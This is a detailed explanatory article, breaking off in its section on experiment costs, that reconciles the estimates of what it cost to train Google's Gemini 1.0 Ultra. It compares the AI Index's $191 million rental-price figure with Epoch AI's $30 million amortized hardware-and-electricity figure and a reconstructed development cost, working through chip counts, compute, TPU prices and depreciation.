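# What it cost to train Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra: the competing estimates

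## The model, the published figures and the computing behind them

Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the largest of three AI models that Google announced together in December 2023. The others were the mid-sized Pro and the small Nano, which runs on a user's own device. Ultra takes in text, images, audio and video and produces text and images. Google presented it as a rival to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and compared the two in the charts in *Introducing Gemini*. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), claimed that Ultra had achieved the best result to date on 30 of 32 standard tests. Google has never said how much the training cost.

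The best-known outside estimate is $191 million, from the 2024 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of AI. The Index worked with the research group Epoch AI and priced the computing at cloud rental rates. (The 2025 edition has $192 million, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*.) Voronoi's *Google's Gemini Ultra Cost $191M to Develop* wrongly presents the $191 million as the cost of development. The Index priced only the final training run, the one that produced the model Google released, and left out experiments, failed runs and later tuning.

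*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also gives two other estimates. The first, about $30 million, covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the same run. The second is the cost of developing the whole model, including experiments and research staff.

| Estimate | What it counts | Who and when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental-price estimate | Computing for the final training run, at a public cloud price | AI Index with Epoch AI, 2024 | $191 million |
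| Amortized estimate | Value the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | about $30 million |
| Development estimate | Amortized computing for experiments and the final run, plus the pay of research staff | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | roughly $130 million (reconstructed) |

The $130 million is a reconstruction from ratios in the paper. It consists of $30 million multiplied by 2.2 to allow for experiments, plus staff pay, which makes up 49% of the total.

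The three estimates are not independent. Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford wrote the 2024 paper, a grant from the AI Index paid for the study, and the Index had already published the paper's cloud-price figures. Any agreement among the estimates about how much computing Gemini Ultra took comes from a shared guess, so it is not evidence that the guess is right.

### What Google disclosed and what others added

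The guess is about the number of chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so a thousand chips running for ten hours use ten thousand chip-hours. The chips are TPU v4s, the fourth generation of Google's own AI chip, which Google rents out through its cloud business but does not sell. Calculating the chip-hours of the final run requires the number of chips and the length of the run, and Google has published neither.

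Most of what Google did publish describes how the machines were connected. The Gemini Team wrote that Ultra took "a large fleet" of TPU v4 chips in several data centers. Google installs these chips in pods of 4,096. For Ultra, it linked pods in different buildings over its own network to train one model in sync, and kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each pod as spares. Pro needed only weeks and a fraction of Ultra's resources. Google declined to give specifics to the trade publication DCD. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, confirmed only that training had run at multiple sites, with multiple clusters of machines at each.

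One disclosed figure is goodput, the share of a run's elapsed time spent on useful new steps rather than recovering from breakdowns. For Google's largest training job, it rose from 85% to 97%. An outsider who knew the start and end dates could therefore treat nearly all the time between them as working time.

In the notebook for their estimate, Epoch AI's analysts credited SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, with a count of seven pods plus another seven, which together hold 57,344 chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had amassed 77,000 TPU v4 chips for the Gemini effort. Both counts can be true, since Google may well have amassed more chips for the whole effort, including smaller models and experiments, than it used for the final run of Ultra. Epoch AI records 57,000 and notes that precise details were not available.

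Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the training run at around 100 days, close to the 90 or so that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B. The accompanying chart of training times uses Epoch's data, though, so the report is hardly independent confirmation.

### From chips to computing

There is a way to check whether such numbers hang together, which is to ask how much arithmetic they imply. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of them in a training run is its training compute:

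training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is how fast one chip could calculate if it never had to wait. For TPU v4, it is 275 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format usual for training, a figure confirmed by Google's own researchers in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Utilization is the share of that peak that a run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, puts typical utilization for large runs at 30–50%.

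Running 55,000 chips for 100 days would take 132 million chip-hours. At full peak speed, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (13 followed by 25 zeros) in those 8.64 million seconds. Epoch estimates that training Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 38% of that maximum. This utilization is well within the typical range.

This example is a reconstruction, because it uses 55,000 chips and Epoch recorded 57,000. The lower number would fit 14 pods with two or three of the 64 blocks in each kept as spares, but Google has not said how many it held back. Using 57,000 chips changes the results only slightly, to 136.8 million chip-hours and 37% utilization.

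If The Information's count of 77,000 chips is correct and training took 100 days, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean a utilization of only 27%, a bit below the typical range. At 38% utilization, the training compute would instead be about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 38% is also inferred rather than measured. It is the value needed to make the other numbers consistent, so its plausibility shows only that the guesses are compatible with one another.

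### Where Epoch's compute estimate comes from

Epoch prefers to estimate compute by counting operations rather than from hardware. For a standard language model, the number of operations is about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data (parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Google disclosed neither the number of parameters in Gemini Ultra nor the amount of training data. It said it set the amount of data using a rule from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, but using that rule requires knowing the computing budget, which is the unknown here.

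So Epoch combined two weaker kinds of evidence: Gemini Ultra's test scores and "guesstimates about the hardware setup". The quoted phrase comes from Epoch's note on the model in *Compute-intensive models*, a public view of its database.

The second kind works because models with more training compute tend to score higher. As Epoch describes its general procedure, the analysts collect test scores for models whose compute they know, and fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test. They then use each curve to find the compute that would ordinarily produce the score of the model in question. With many tests, they take the median of the resulting estimates.

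Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn, and reports an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3 405B, the closest in scale to Gemini Ultra, the estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the much smaller DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was too high by a factor of more than four. Developers also learn over time to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to newer models would underestimate the compute used for an older one like Gemini Ultra.

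In Epoch's notebook, the hardware evidence alone gives an estimate of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The combined estimate is lower, presumably because the test scores gave a smaller figure.

Epoch's combined estimate was about 9 × 10²⁵ in February 2024, according to the background text of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Epoch has since cut it by almost half, to 5 × 10²⁵, though Google has disclosed nothing new that would explain the change. If the AI Index had used the older figure, with the same chips at the same utilization, its $191 million estimate would have been about $340 million.

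The notebook's hardware estimate also has an inconsistency in the training time, which was three to six months in the text but one to six in the code. One of the two must be a mistake. If the code is wrong, correcting it raises the midpoint of the range (on a logarithmic scale) from about two and a half months to a little over four, and the hardware estimate from 6 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁶ FLOP. The notebook also assumed a utilization of 40–60%, which is higher than Epoch's own typical range, and a lower value would bring the estimate back down. At 40% utilization for four months, 14 pods give about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 77,000 chips about 8.8 × 10²⁵. Giving more weight to the larger chip count leads to an estimate near 8 × 10²⁵, which seems at least as reasonable as Epoch's figure on the hardware evidence.

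Patel and Nishball (2023) made an even higher forecast in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, published in August 2023, before the model came out. They predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's training compute by a factor of five by the end of the year, which is about 10²⁶ FLOP using Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch's current estimate for Gemini Ultra is only 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4.

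Epoch acknowledges that its estimate is uncertain, labelling it "Low-precision" in one listing and "Speculative" in the other. Epoch defines "Speculative" as a 90% interval extending a factor of 31 in either direction. For this model, that range is far too wide at the top. Thirty-one times 5 × 10²⁵ is about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 77,000 chips running at full peak speed for six months could have done only about a fifth of that. The label is a general category rather than a calculation about Gemini. Estimates from people who have worked through the evidence range from about 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of two.

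### What an error in chip-hours does to the cost

Cottier and colleagues treat the chip-hours of a training run as accurate to within a factor of three. That margin is wider than that spread, which is probably sensible because utilization is uncertain too. The formulas show why even an error that large doesn't matter to the dispute between $191 million and $30 million.

The rental-price estimate is chip-hours times a price per chip-hour. The amortized estimate is chip-hours times the sum of the value a chip loses in an hour and the cost of an hour's electricity. The development estimate scales up the amortized estimate to include experiments and adds staff pay, which is calculated separately. Every computing cost in the table is therefore proportional to chip-hours.

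If the true number of chip-hours was three times the 132 million in the example, the rental-price estimate would rise to $573 million and the amortized estimate to $90 million. If it was a third of 132 million, they would fall to about $64 million and $10 million. The rental-price estimate is 6.4 times the amortized estimate in every case, so better information from Google about its chips and dates would change both figures but not their ratio.

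A fourth figure comes from *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025), which reproduces a table by Thompson (2024). The table lists Gemini as using 57,000 chips for 100 days, or 136.8 million chip-hours, at a cost of $440 million at retail prices. The chip-hours are within 4% of those in the example above, but the cost is more than double the AI Index's. Per chip-hour, the $440 million works out at about $3.20, the $191 million at about $1.45 and the $30 million at about 23 cents.

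## The $191 million figure: the same computing at cloud rental prices

The $3.20 and the $1.45 are almost certainly two Google prices for the same chip. *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, by the Google Cloud executives Vahdat and Lohmeyer, gave TPU v4's list price as $3.22 per chip-hour on the day Google announced Gemini. At that price, 136.8 million chip-hours cost $440.5 million, which matches the $440 million in *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics*. The AI Index used less than half that price, apparently Google's rate for three-year rental commitments.

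### How the AI Index priced a training run

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* puts the cost of Gemini Ultra at $191.4 million. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman led the work on the estimate at Epoch AI. From Epoch's database, they kept the models released since September 2015 that used more training compute than the median model of their time. Of these 138 models, only 48 had enough public information for an estimate. Often the developer had not disclosed the training time or the hardware, and in other cases the chips had no cloud price.

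Most of the method consists of rules for choosing the price per chip-hour. Combining the Index's appendix with the fuller account by Cottier and colleagues, they are:

1. Identify the chip and the cloud company that the developer would most likely have rented it from. For Google's labs this is Google Cloud, and for OpenAI it is Microsoft Azure.
2. Estimate when the developer arranged the hardware, by counting back from the publication date by the length of the training run plus two months.
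3. Find the company's price for the chip around that date, using archived copies of the price lists of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.
4. Take the rate for a three-year commitment.
5. Multiply it by the chip-hours of the final training run.

Counting back two months and a 100-day run from the model's announcement in early December 2023 gives a date around the end of June. Cottier and colleagues call the two months an educated guess, and say the choice made little difference because they had few prices and those were stable. TPU v4 was certainly for rent by then, since Google was inviting customers to apply for whole pods on its *Cloud TPU* page in an archived copy from December 2022.

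The database for the 2024 paper held only 90 rental prices for 2015 to 2023, so the estimators had to fill gaps. If they had no price for the right date, they used the same company's price for the chip at another date, or another company's price if there was none. If a company had no three-year rate, they estimated one from its other rates and its average discount. If they had no price for the exact version of a chip, they used one for the general type.

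### The sum for Gemini Ultra

With the 132 million chip-hours from the earlier example, the sum comes out to the dollar:

132,000,000 chip-hours × $1.45 = $191,400,000

The $1.45 rate is a reconstruction, but Google's prices for other chips support it. Google Cloud lists two later chips, TPU v5p and TPU v5e, at $4.20 and $1.20 per chip-hour. Their three-year rates are $1.89 and $0.54, exactly 45% of the list prices. For TPU v4, 45% of the $3.22 list price is $1.449.

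Gemini Ultra's total also ends in five zeros, which suggests that someone multiplied round numbers, such as 55,000 chips, 100 days and $1.45 per chip-hour. The same chart gives less rounded costs for GPT-4 ($78,352,034) and PaLM, an earlier Google model ($12,389,056). Using the 57,000 chips in Epoch's database instead would have given $198.4 million.

The appendix prescribes the three-year rate, although other combinations of price and chip-hours also give $191 million. For example, Google's one-year rates for the later chips are 70% of the list price, which for TPU v4 would be about $2.25 per chip-hour, and 85 million chip-hours at that rate cost about $191 million. But the chips would then have needed a utilization of about 60% to reach Epoch's current compute estimate, well above the typical range.

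The choice of rate matters more than the uncertainty about the number of chips:

| Google's rate for TPU v4 | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 132 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $3.22 | $425 million |
| One-year commitment (inferred) | about $2.25 | about $298 million |
| Three-year commitment (inferred) | about $1.45 | $191 million |

The $440 million figure is therefore not evidence of a bigger training run. Nearly all of the difference from $191 million is the discount.

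### Why use a three-year price for a 100-day run?

At first glance, the three-year rate seems an odd choice. A customer who rented 55,000 chips for three years at $1.45 an hour each would owe about $2.1 billion, and the 100 days of training would account for only 9% of that. The training would cost $191 million only if the customer had a use for the chips on the other 995 days.

Cottier and colleagues chose the three-year rate because large customers don't pay list prices. They asked cloud companies for a few custom quotes and found that actual prices were negotiable and could be far below the published ones. They concluded that the three-year rate of $1.45 was the closest, on average, to what a developer would be offered, even for a shorter commitment.

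This seems reasonable to me as a rule for dozens of models, though "a few" quotes is thin evidence for any one of them.

SemiAnalysis' *tpuv5e the new benchmark in cost* also distinguished the list price of Google's chips from the discounted prices Google was offering, but that does not establish how large a discount a customer could have had on 55,000 of them.

Google may not have had enough TPU v4 chips to rent out in one place to match Gemini Ultra's hardware. Google Cloud described its TPU v4 cluster in Oklahoma as probably the world's largest publicly available hub for machine learning. The cluster's peak speed was 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which implies about 32,700 chips, or eight pods. Matching Gemini Ultra's hardware would have taken two-thirds more chips than that. Google might have given a bigger discount for such a large order, or charged extra because it would have displaced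 other customers.

According to an older version of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, customers could rent whole pods only with an evaluation quota or a commitment of one or three years. If the same terms applied to TPU v4, the shortest standard contract, one year, would have cost about $1.1 billion for 55,000 chips. The $191 million is best understood as a 100-day share of a longer rental.

### What the price covers

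A cloud company's hourly price has to cover its chips, servers, network, electricity, cooling, buildings and staff. The company also sets the price to cover the hours when nobody rents the chips and to make a profit. It offers the discount for a long commitment partly because the commitment removes much of the risk of idle chips.

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* (total cost of ownership) distinguishes the internal cost of a chip-hour, which is what it costs the company that designs and operates the chip, from the external cost, which includes the seller's margin. SemiAnalysis estimates the internal cost of Ironwood, a much newer and faster Google chip, at about $1.03 per chip-hour. If a TPU v4 costs Google no more than that, the internal cost of Gemini Ultra's final run was at most about $136 million. This bound is rough because it relies on a cost model of a different chip.

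The Index's appendix cautions that some developers bought their hardware instead of renting it, so their true costs may differ. This applies especially to Google, which designs and owns its chips and rents them out, so it doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin when it trains its own model. Cottier and colleagues therefore expect rental prices to overestimate the cost of most frontier models, and consider them less reliable for individual models whose developers own their hardware or have a special partnership with a cloud company.

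One argument for using the rental price is that Google couldn't rent chips to customers while they were training Gemini, so the price measures the income it gave up. This holds only if customers would have rented the chips at that price, and it's doubtful that Google could have found customers for 14 more pods at short notice.

The rental-price estimate leaves out researchers' pay, the cost of acquiring training data, and all computing outside the final training run.

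### The figure in later editions

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI put Gemini Ultra at $192 million, GPT-4 at $79 million and Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million. Both editions adjusted for inflation, but that probably doesn't explain the extra $1 million for Gemini Ultra, because a year of US inflation at about 3% would have added nearly $6 million. Epoch had revised other estimates by much larger percentages. Its figure for the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still use, fell from $930 to $670, and its figure for Llama 2 70B fell from $3.9 million to about $3 million.

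Gemini Ultra was still the most expensive model in the chart, ahead of every 2024 model whose cost Epoch could estimate. This is mostly because of how much computing it used. Dividing the 2025 costs by Epoch's compute estimates gives about $38 million per 10²⁵ FLOP for both Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, and $45 million for Llama 3.1 405B. The ranking is weak evidence of which company actually spent more, since Meta trained Llama on Nvidia chips and Google used its own.

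Comparisons between models also depend on calculating their costs the same way. The geophysics paper's table lists Llama 3 405B at about $125 million, so Gemini looks 3.5 times as expensive. In the AI Index, Gemini is only 13% more expensive. Taking Gemini's cost from one source and Llama's from the other could give a different ratio again.

The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has no section on training costs, unlike in the two previous editions. It covers training compute, power and carbon emissions instead. A likely reason is the lack of data. The 2025 edition warned that companies were disclosing less about training, and by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were withholding the training duration of several of their largest models. Analysts can still estimate compute from test scores, but to estimate the rental cost they also need to know which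 chip was used and how efficiently it ran.

### The case for rental prices

The method's main advantage is that its prices are public. Google has never sold a TPU v4, so the chip has no purchase price and its cost to Google has to be estimated. The rental price is a real price for the same chip, and a reader who disagrees with the three-year discount can recalculate the total at another rate with one multiplication.

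Rental prices also work well for measuring trends. Cottier and colleagues found that, at rental prices, the cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.5 per year since 2016 (90% interval 2.1 to 3.1). Their estimates from hardware and electricity gave a factor of 2.4 (interval 2.0 to 2.9). If rental prices overstate costs by a similar factor every year, the error cancels out of the growth rate but remains in the figure for any single model.

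The cloud rental price is the right one for estimating what a training run would cost an organization without its own chips. Stanford HAI introduced its 2024 estimates with the concern that rising costs had effectively shut universities out of building leading models. A university doesn't own enough chips for a run like Gemini Ultra's, and it has no cloud business to supply them at cost. For a group like this, $191 million is a fair first guess at the computing bill, provided it could find enough chips to rent and negotiate a similar discount.

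## The $30 million figure: hardware wear and electricity

Google owned the chips that trained Gemini Ultra and still had them afterward, so the amortized estimate includes only hardware wear and electricity. Cottier and colleagues recommend this method over rental prices for frontier models wherever the data allow it. Their paper gives the formulas but not the calculation for Gemini Ultra, so the one below is a reconstruction that uses the 132 million chip-hours from the earlier example.

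### What a TPU v4 cost Google

The least certain input is the price of the chip. Cottier and colleagues had no sale price to use, so they made one estimate they considered too low and another they considered too high, and took a value in between.

The low estimate starts from Nvidia's H100, a newer GPU (the type of chip that most AI companies other than Google train on). Making an H100 with its share of a server costs an estimated $8,665. TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's speed, but it came out more than a year earlier, when the same performance cost about 1.48 times as much. Multiplying these three figures gives roughly $3,570 for a TPU v4 with its share of a server, or $2,203 for the chip alone. This leaves out research and development, and the extra cost of making chips in smaller numbers than Nvidia does.

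The high estimate, $12,119, is what a GPU as fast as TPU v4 would have sold for. It seems to be based on Nvidia's A100, which cost $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022. The midpoint of those prices is $13,750, and TPU v4 has about 88% of the A100's peak speed. Multiplying the midpoint by the unrounded speed ratio gives $12,119 to the nearest dollar. This overstates Google's cost because it includes Nvidia's profit.

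The paper's final figure is $5,176, intended as the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). The correct value is $5,167, so someone probably swapped two digits, but the error is too small to matter. Using an ordinary average instead, about $7,160, would add some $10 million to the cost of the run.

A chip also needs a server and a network. For three generations of Nvidia hardware, a complete server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as its GPUs alone, and Cottier and colleagues applied a factor of 1.64 to TPUs. They then multiplied by 1.23 because they assumed that the network connecting the servers makes up 19% of the total cost. Both factors come from Nvidia systems, and the authors say they are quite unsure whether the network share is right for TPUs. The result is about $10,500 for each new chip, including its share of the server and network.

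### From a new chip to 100 days of wear

"Wear" is mostly obsolescence, since a chip loses value as newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value at the same rate that performance per dollar improves, 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 38% more performance each year (10^0.14 ≈ 1.38), so a year-old chip is worth about 72% of its original price (1/1.38).

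The $30 million estimate leaves out hardware failures. When a research group trained the language model BLOOM on 384 GPUs, one or two failed per week, so the GPUs would have lasted 3.7 years on average even if every failure had destroyed one. The paper adds that Nvidia replaces defective parts under warranty. The warranty argument doesn't apply to Google's own chips, though their failure rate may well be similar.

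The method has two formulas for hardware:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

wear = start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 converted to a continuous rate (0.14 × ln 10). A TPU's age is counted from the date Google announced the chip. The start of training is the model's publication date minus the length of the training run and 60 days for testing and writing up. For Gemini Ultra, this gives a start date in late June 2023, when the TPU v4 design was about 2.1 years old.

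The wear formula approximates a curve with a straight line, which overstates the loss by about 4%, or $1 million, for a 100-day run.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that Gemini Ultra's hardware could draw up to 35 megawatts of electricity, including cooling and losses in power distribution, and that TPUs use on average 43% of their maximum power. That gives an average draw of 15 megawatts, or 36 million kilowatt-hours over 2,400 hours. At about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the US industrial price in 2023, the electricity costs $2.9 million.

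| Step (reconstruction) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | geometric mean of $2,203 and $12,119 | $5,176 |
| Chip with server and network | × 1.64 × 1.23 | about $10,500 |
| Value at the start of training | ÷ 1.97, for 2.1 years of age | about $5,300 |
| Value lost per hour | × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 | about 20 cents |
| Wear over the run | × 132 million chip-hours | $26 million |
| Electricity | 36 million kWh × 8 cents | $3 million |
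| Total | | $29 million |

The total rounds to the published $30 million. Of the $26 million of hardware wear, about $13 million is for the chips, $8 million for the rest of the servers and $5 million for the network.

### The acquisition cost

The amortized estimate counts only the small part of the hardware's value used up in training, but Google had to obtain all of the hardware first. At $10,500 per chip, including servers and networking, 55,000 chips cost about $580 million, and the 57,000 chips in Epoch's database cost about $600 million. This acquisition cost is about twenty times the amortized estimate. It is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether it can afford to enter the field, since the amortized estimate assumes that the owner has other work for the chips afterwards.

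An accountant might instead write off the $580 million of hardware evenly over its useful life, which *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts at four to five years for a GPU cluster. That would charge $32–40 million to a 100-day run, or $35–43 million with electricity, so the low total doesn't depend on the particular depreciation curve.

### Why the rental price is six times higher

The rental-price estimate uses the same chip-hours, so the whole gap lies in the cost of one hour. Two choices in the amortized method account for most of it:

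| Calculation | Cost per chip-hour | Cost of 132 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized estimate | $0.22 | $29 million |
| Same, with TPUs priced like equivalent GPUs | $0.48 | $63 million |
| Same, also ignoring the chips' age | $0.92 | $122 million |
| Three-year rental price | $1.45 | $191 million |

Using the GPU price of $12,119 instead of $5,176 multiplies the hardware cost by 2.3. Treating the chips as new doubles it. The remaining factor of about 1.6 covers the cost of capital and the buildings, staff, idle hours and profit included in a rental price. The cost of capital alone comes to $8 million, assuming a rate of 10% a year for 100 days on the chips, which were worth about $290 million when training began.

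This breakdown is arithmetic, and Google may not set its prices this way. For the newer Ironwood chip, Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's full cost of ownership is about 44% below that of Nvidia's GB200, and that an outside customer renting from Google may pay up to 30% less than the GB200's cost. These estimates imply a markup of at least 25% over Google's own cost. If the markup on TPU v4 was close to that, Google's full cost per chip-hour must have been far above 22 cents, because buildings, staff and capital would have to account for most of the gap. But the customer Patel and colleagues had in mind was Anthropic, which was ordering a million chips and probably got a better deal than most.

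### Why the gap is usually smaller

Across all the models in their study, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that rental prices gave costs only about twice as high on average. Seven models appear both in the AI Index's 2024 list of rental-price estimates, which Voronoi reproduces, and in Epoch AI's current table of amortized costs:

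| Model | Chips | Rental-price estimate | Amortized estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | TPU | $1.3 million | $200,000 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | TPU | $191 million | $30 million | 6.4 |
| PaLM | TPU | $12.4 million | $3 million | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 | GPU | $4.3 million | $2 million | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | GPU | $78 million | $40 million | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | GPU | $160,000 | $90,000 | 1.8 |
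| Megatron-Turing NLG | GPU | $6.4 million | $4 million | 1.6 |

The ratios are rough because Epoch rounds its costs heavily, but they differ clearly between GPUs and TPUs. A developer that buys GPUs pays Nvidia's markup, so both estimates include it. Google designs its own TPUs, so the markup on them is included only in the rental price.

In the current version of the paper, 22 of the 41 models in the main sample used no TPUs, which lowers the average. But if the other 19 all had ratios of four to seven, the average would still be well above two, so some of them must have had smaller gaps, perhaps because Google trained them on newer chips. GPU models can also have larger gaps than those in the table. Llama 3.1 405B, which came out after the study's cutoff, costs $170 million at rental prices in the 2025 AI Index and $50 million in Epoch's table, a ratio of 3.4.

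### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

At rental prices, the estimate for Gemini Ultra is much higher than the one for GPT-4, $191 million against $78 million. When the hardware cost is amortized, it is lower, $30 million against $40 million, even though Epoch estimates that Gemini Ultra used 2.4 times as much computing.

In the first version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues called the Gemini figure "surprisingly low" and gave two reasons: Google makes its own TPUs and so avoids the high markup on GPUs, and TPU v4 had lost more than half its value by the time training began. The current version does not include this passage.

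The markup is a much better explanation than the depreciation. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to acquire, and *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100s for the model. That is $32,000 per chip, including the server and network, or three times the figure for a TPU v4. The A100 has a slightly higher peak speed, so OpenAI's hardware cost about 2.7 times as much for the same performance.

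Depreciation lowers the cost of both models. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, two years after the assumed date of the first A100 deliveries, so its chips had also lost much of their value. The difference in chip age makes Gemini Ultra only slightly cheaper relative to GPT-4.

The claim that GPT-4 cost more than Gemini Ultra is weak because it depends heavily on a guess about the price of a TPU. If the true price was $7,200, the arithmetic mean of the two estimates, Gemini Ultra's amortized cost would be about $39 million, the same as GPT-4's.

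### How wrong could it be?

For models trained on TPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, which is $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. The largest sources of error are the chip-hours and the chip price, which they trust only to within a factor of four.

The $191 million estimate lies outside this interval, but an error in chip-hours would change both estimates, so the chip price is a more informative test. A TPU v4 would have to cost about $38,000, three times the price of an equivalent GPU, for wear and electricity to reach $191 million, so no plausible error in the chip price makes the two estimates agree.

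The depreciation rate matters very little. The source for the 0.14 gives a range of 0.10 to 0.18. Across all models, a rate of 0.10 lowers the estimates by 15% on average, and 0.18 raises them by 10%. An extreme rate of 0.3 raises them by 30%. The effect is even smaller for Gemini Ultra, because a faster rate makes the chips lose more of their value during training but also leaves them worth less at the start. With chips 2.1 years old, the formula gives 13% less wear at a rate of 0.10, 6% more at 0.18 and 1% less at 0.3. The most that any rate could raise the wear is about 7%.

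Testing the method against real bills is harder, because few developers publish both their computing and their costs. Cottier and colleagues found two cases:

- **OPT-175B**, a language model from Meta. The team's logbook gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortized estimate is $700,000, which is 65% too low, and the rental-price estimate is $1.5 million, 25% too low.
- **BLOOM.** The project had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used 37% of its energy. If the cost was proportional, the final run cost about $1.2 million. The amortized estimate is $800,000 in one place in the paper and $900,000 in another, and the rental-price estimate is $2 million.

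The amortized method came out too low both times, by a factor of 2.8 for OPT-175B and about 1.4 for BLOOM. This is partly expected, because an hourly rate for a cluster looks more like rent than a measure of wear. Neither case is much evidence about Gemini Ultra. Both models were trained with about a hundredth of Gemini Ultra's computing, and on Nvidia GPUs, so they don't test the TPU price.

A third check people often cite is a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If he meant only the final run, both the $40 million and the $78 million figures would be too low. But he didn't say what he was counting. Cottier and colleagues' own figure for GPT-4 is also above $100 million when it includes experiments and staff, so his statement fits their work if he meant the whole project.

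### Newer evidence on what Google paid

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI's 2026 *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates that a TPU v4 cost Broadcom $1,100–1,500 to make and that Google paid $2,700–4,500, with a median of about $3,400. Epoch adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and applies Broadcom's profit margin, which it infers from Broadcom's statements to investors. This is better evidence than scaling from Nvidia chips, although it leaves out what Google spent on its own designers.

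The new median is a third below the $5,176 in the 2024 paper. With everything else unchanged, it would cut the amortized estimate for Gemini Ultra from $29 million to about $20 million.

However, the chips were probably newer than the paper assumed. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Google received about 250,000 TPU v4s between November 2022 and June 2023, more than four times as many as the final run needed. Nobody outside Google knows which chips it used. If they were all new, their value shouldn't be halved, and the estimate at the lower price becomes about $36 million. The two corrections roughly cancel out, and $30 million falls between the results.

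Recent prices also support the factor of two for servers and networks. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the bare chip costs Google about $12,000. The ratio is 2.1, close to the 2.0 obtained by multiplying the 2024 paper's factors. Anthropic may be paying a higher margin than Google does, which would make the true ratio somewhat lower.

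The evidence on depreciation is more mixed. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), a little faster than the 38% in the paper. Google also claimed, according to DCD, that its next chip, TPU v5e, offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of TPU v4. This suggests that the older chip had lost at least half its value by late 2023.

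But progress was uneven, and from 2023 to mid-2024 it was only about 6% a year. At that rate, the chips would have lost less than $5 million in value during Gemini Ultra's training. The $26 million is best read as a fair share of a loss that happens over years, since the chips' market value may have hardly changed in those 100 days.

Epoch AI's current table still lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $30 million in 2023 dollars. The table rounds to one significant figure, so the unrounded estimate could be anywhere from $25 million to $35 million.

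## Adding experiments and research staff

The development estimate starts from the $30 million for the final run and adds experiments and research staff. It requires a list of everyone who built the model, and Cottier and colleagues made it for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Gemini Ultra. The formula is:

development cost = amortized cost of the final run × multiplier for experiments + staff pay

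### The multiplier for experiments

The multiplier is the ratio of all the computing that went into a model to the computing in its final run. It covers experiments, failed runs, evaluation and later tuning. Cottier and colleagues give it a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. None of the evidence for that range comes from Google:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 add 14% to the computing of the main run, a multiplier of 1.14. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because this leaves out failures and other experiments.
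- About 63% of the computing for BLOOM went into smaller models, which gives 2.7.
- The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, one published estimate has one unit of experimentation for every two of training, which gives 1.5. "Training" there includes some retraining and adjustment of settings, so the comparable figure is higher.

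The upper limit of 4 is a judgment that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

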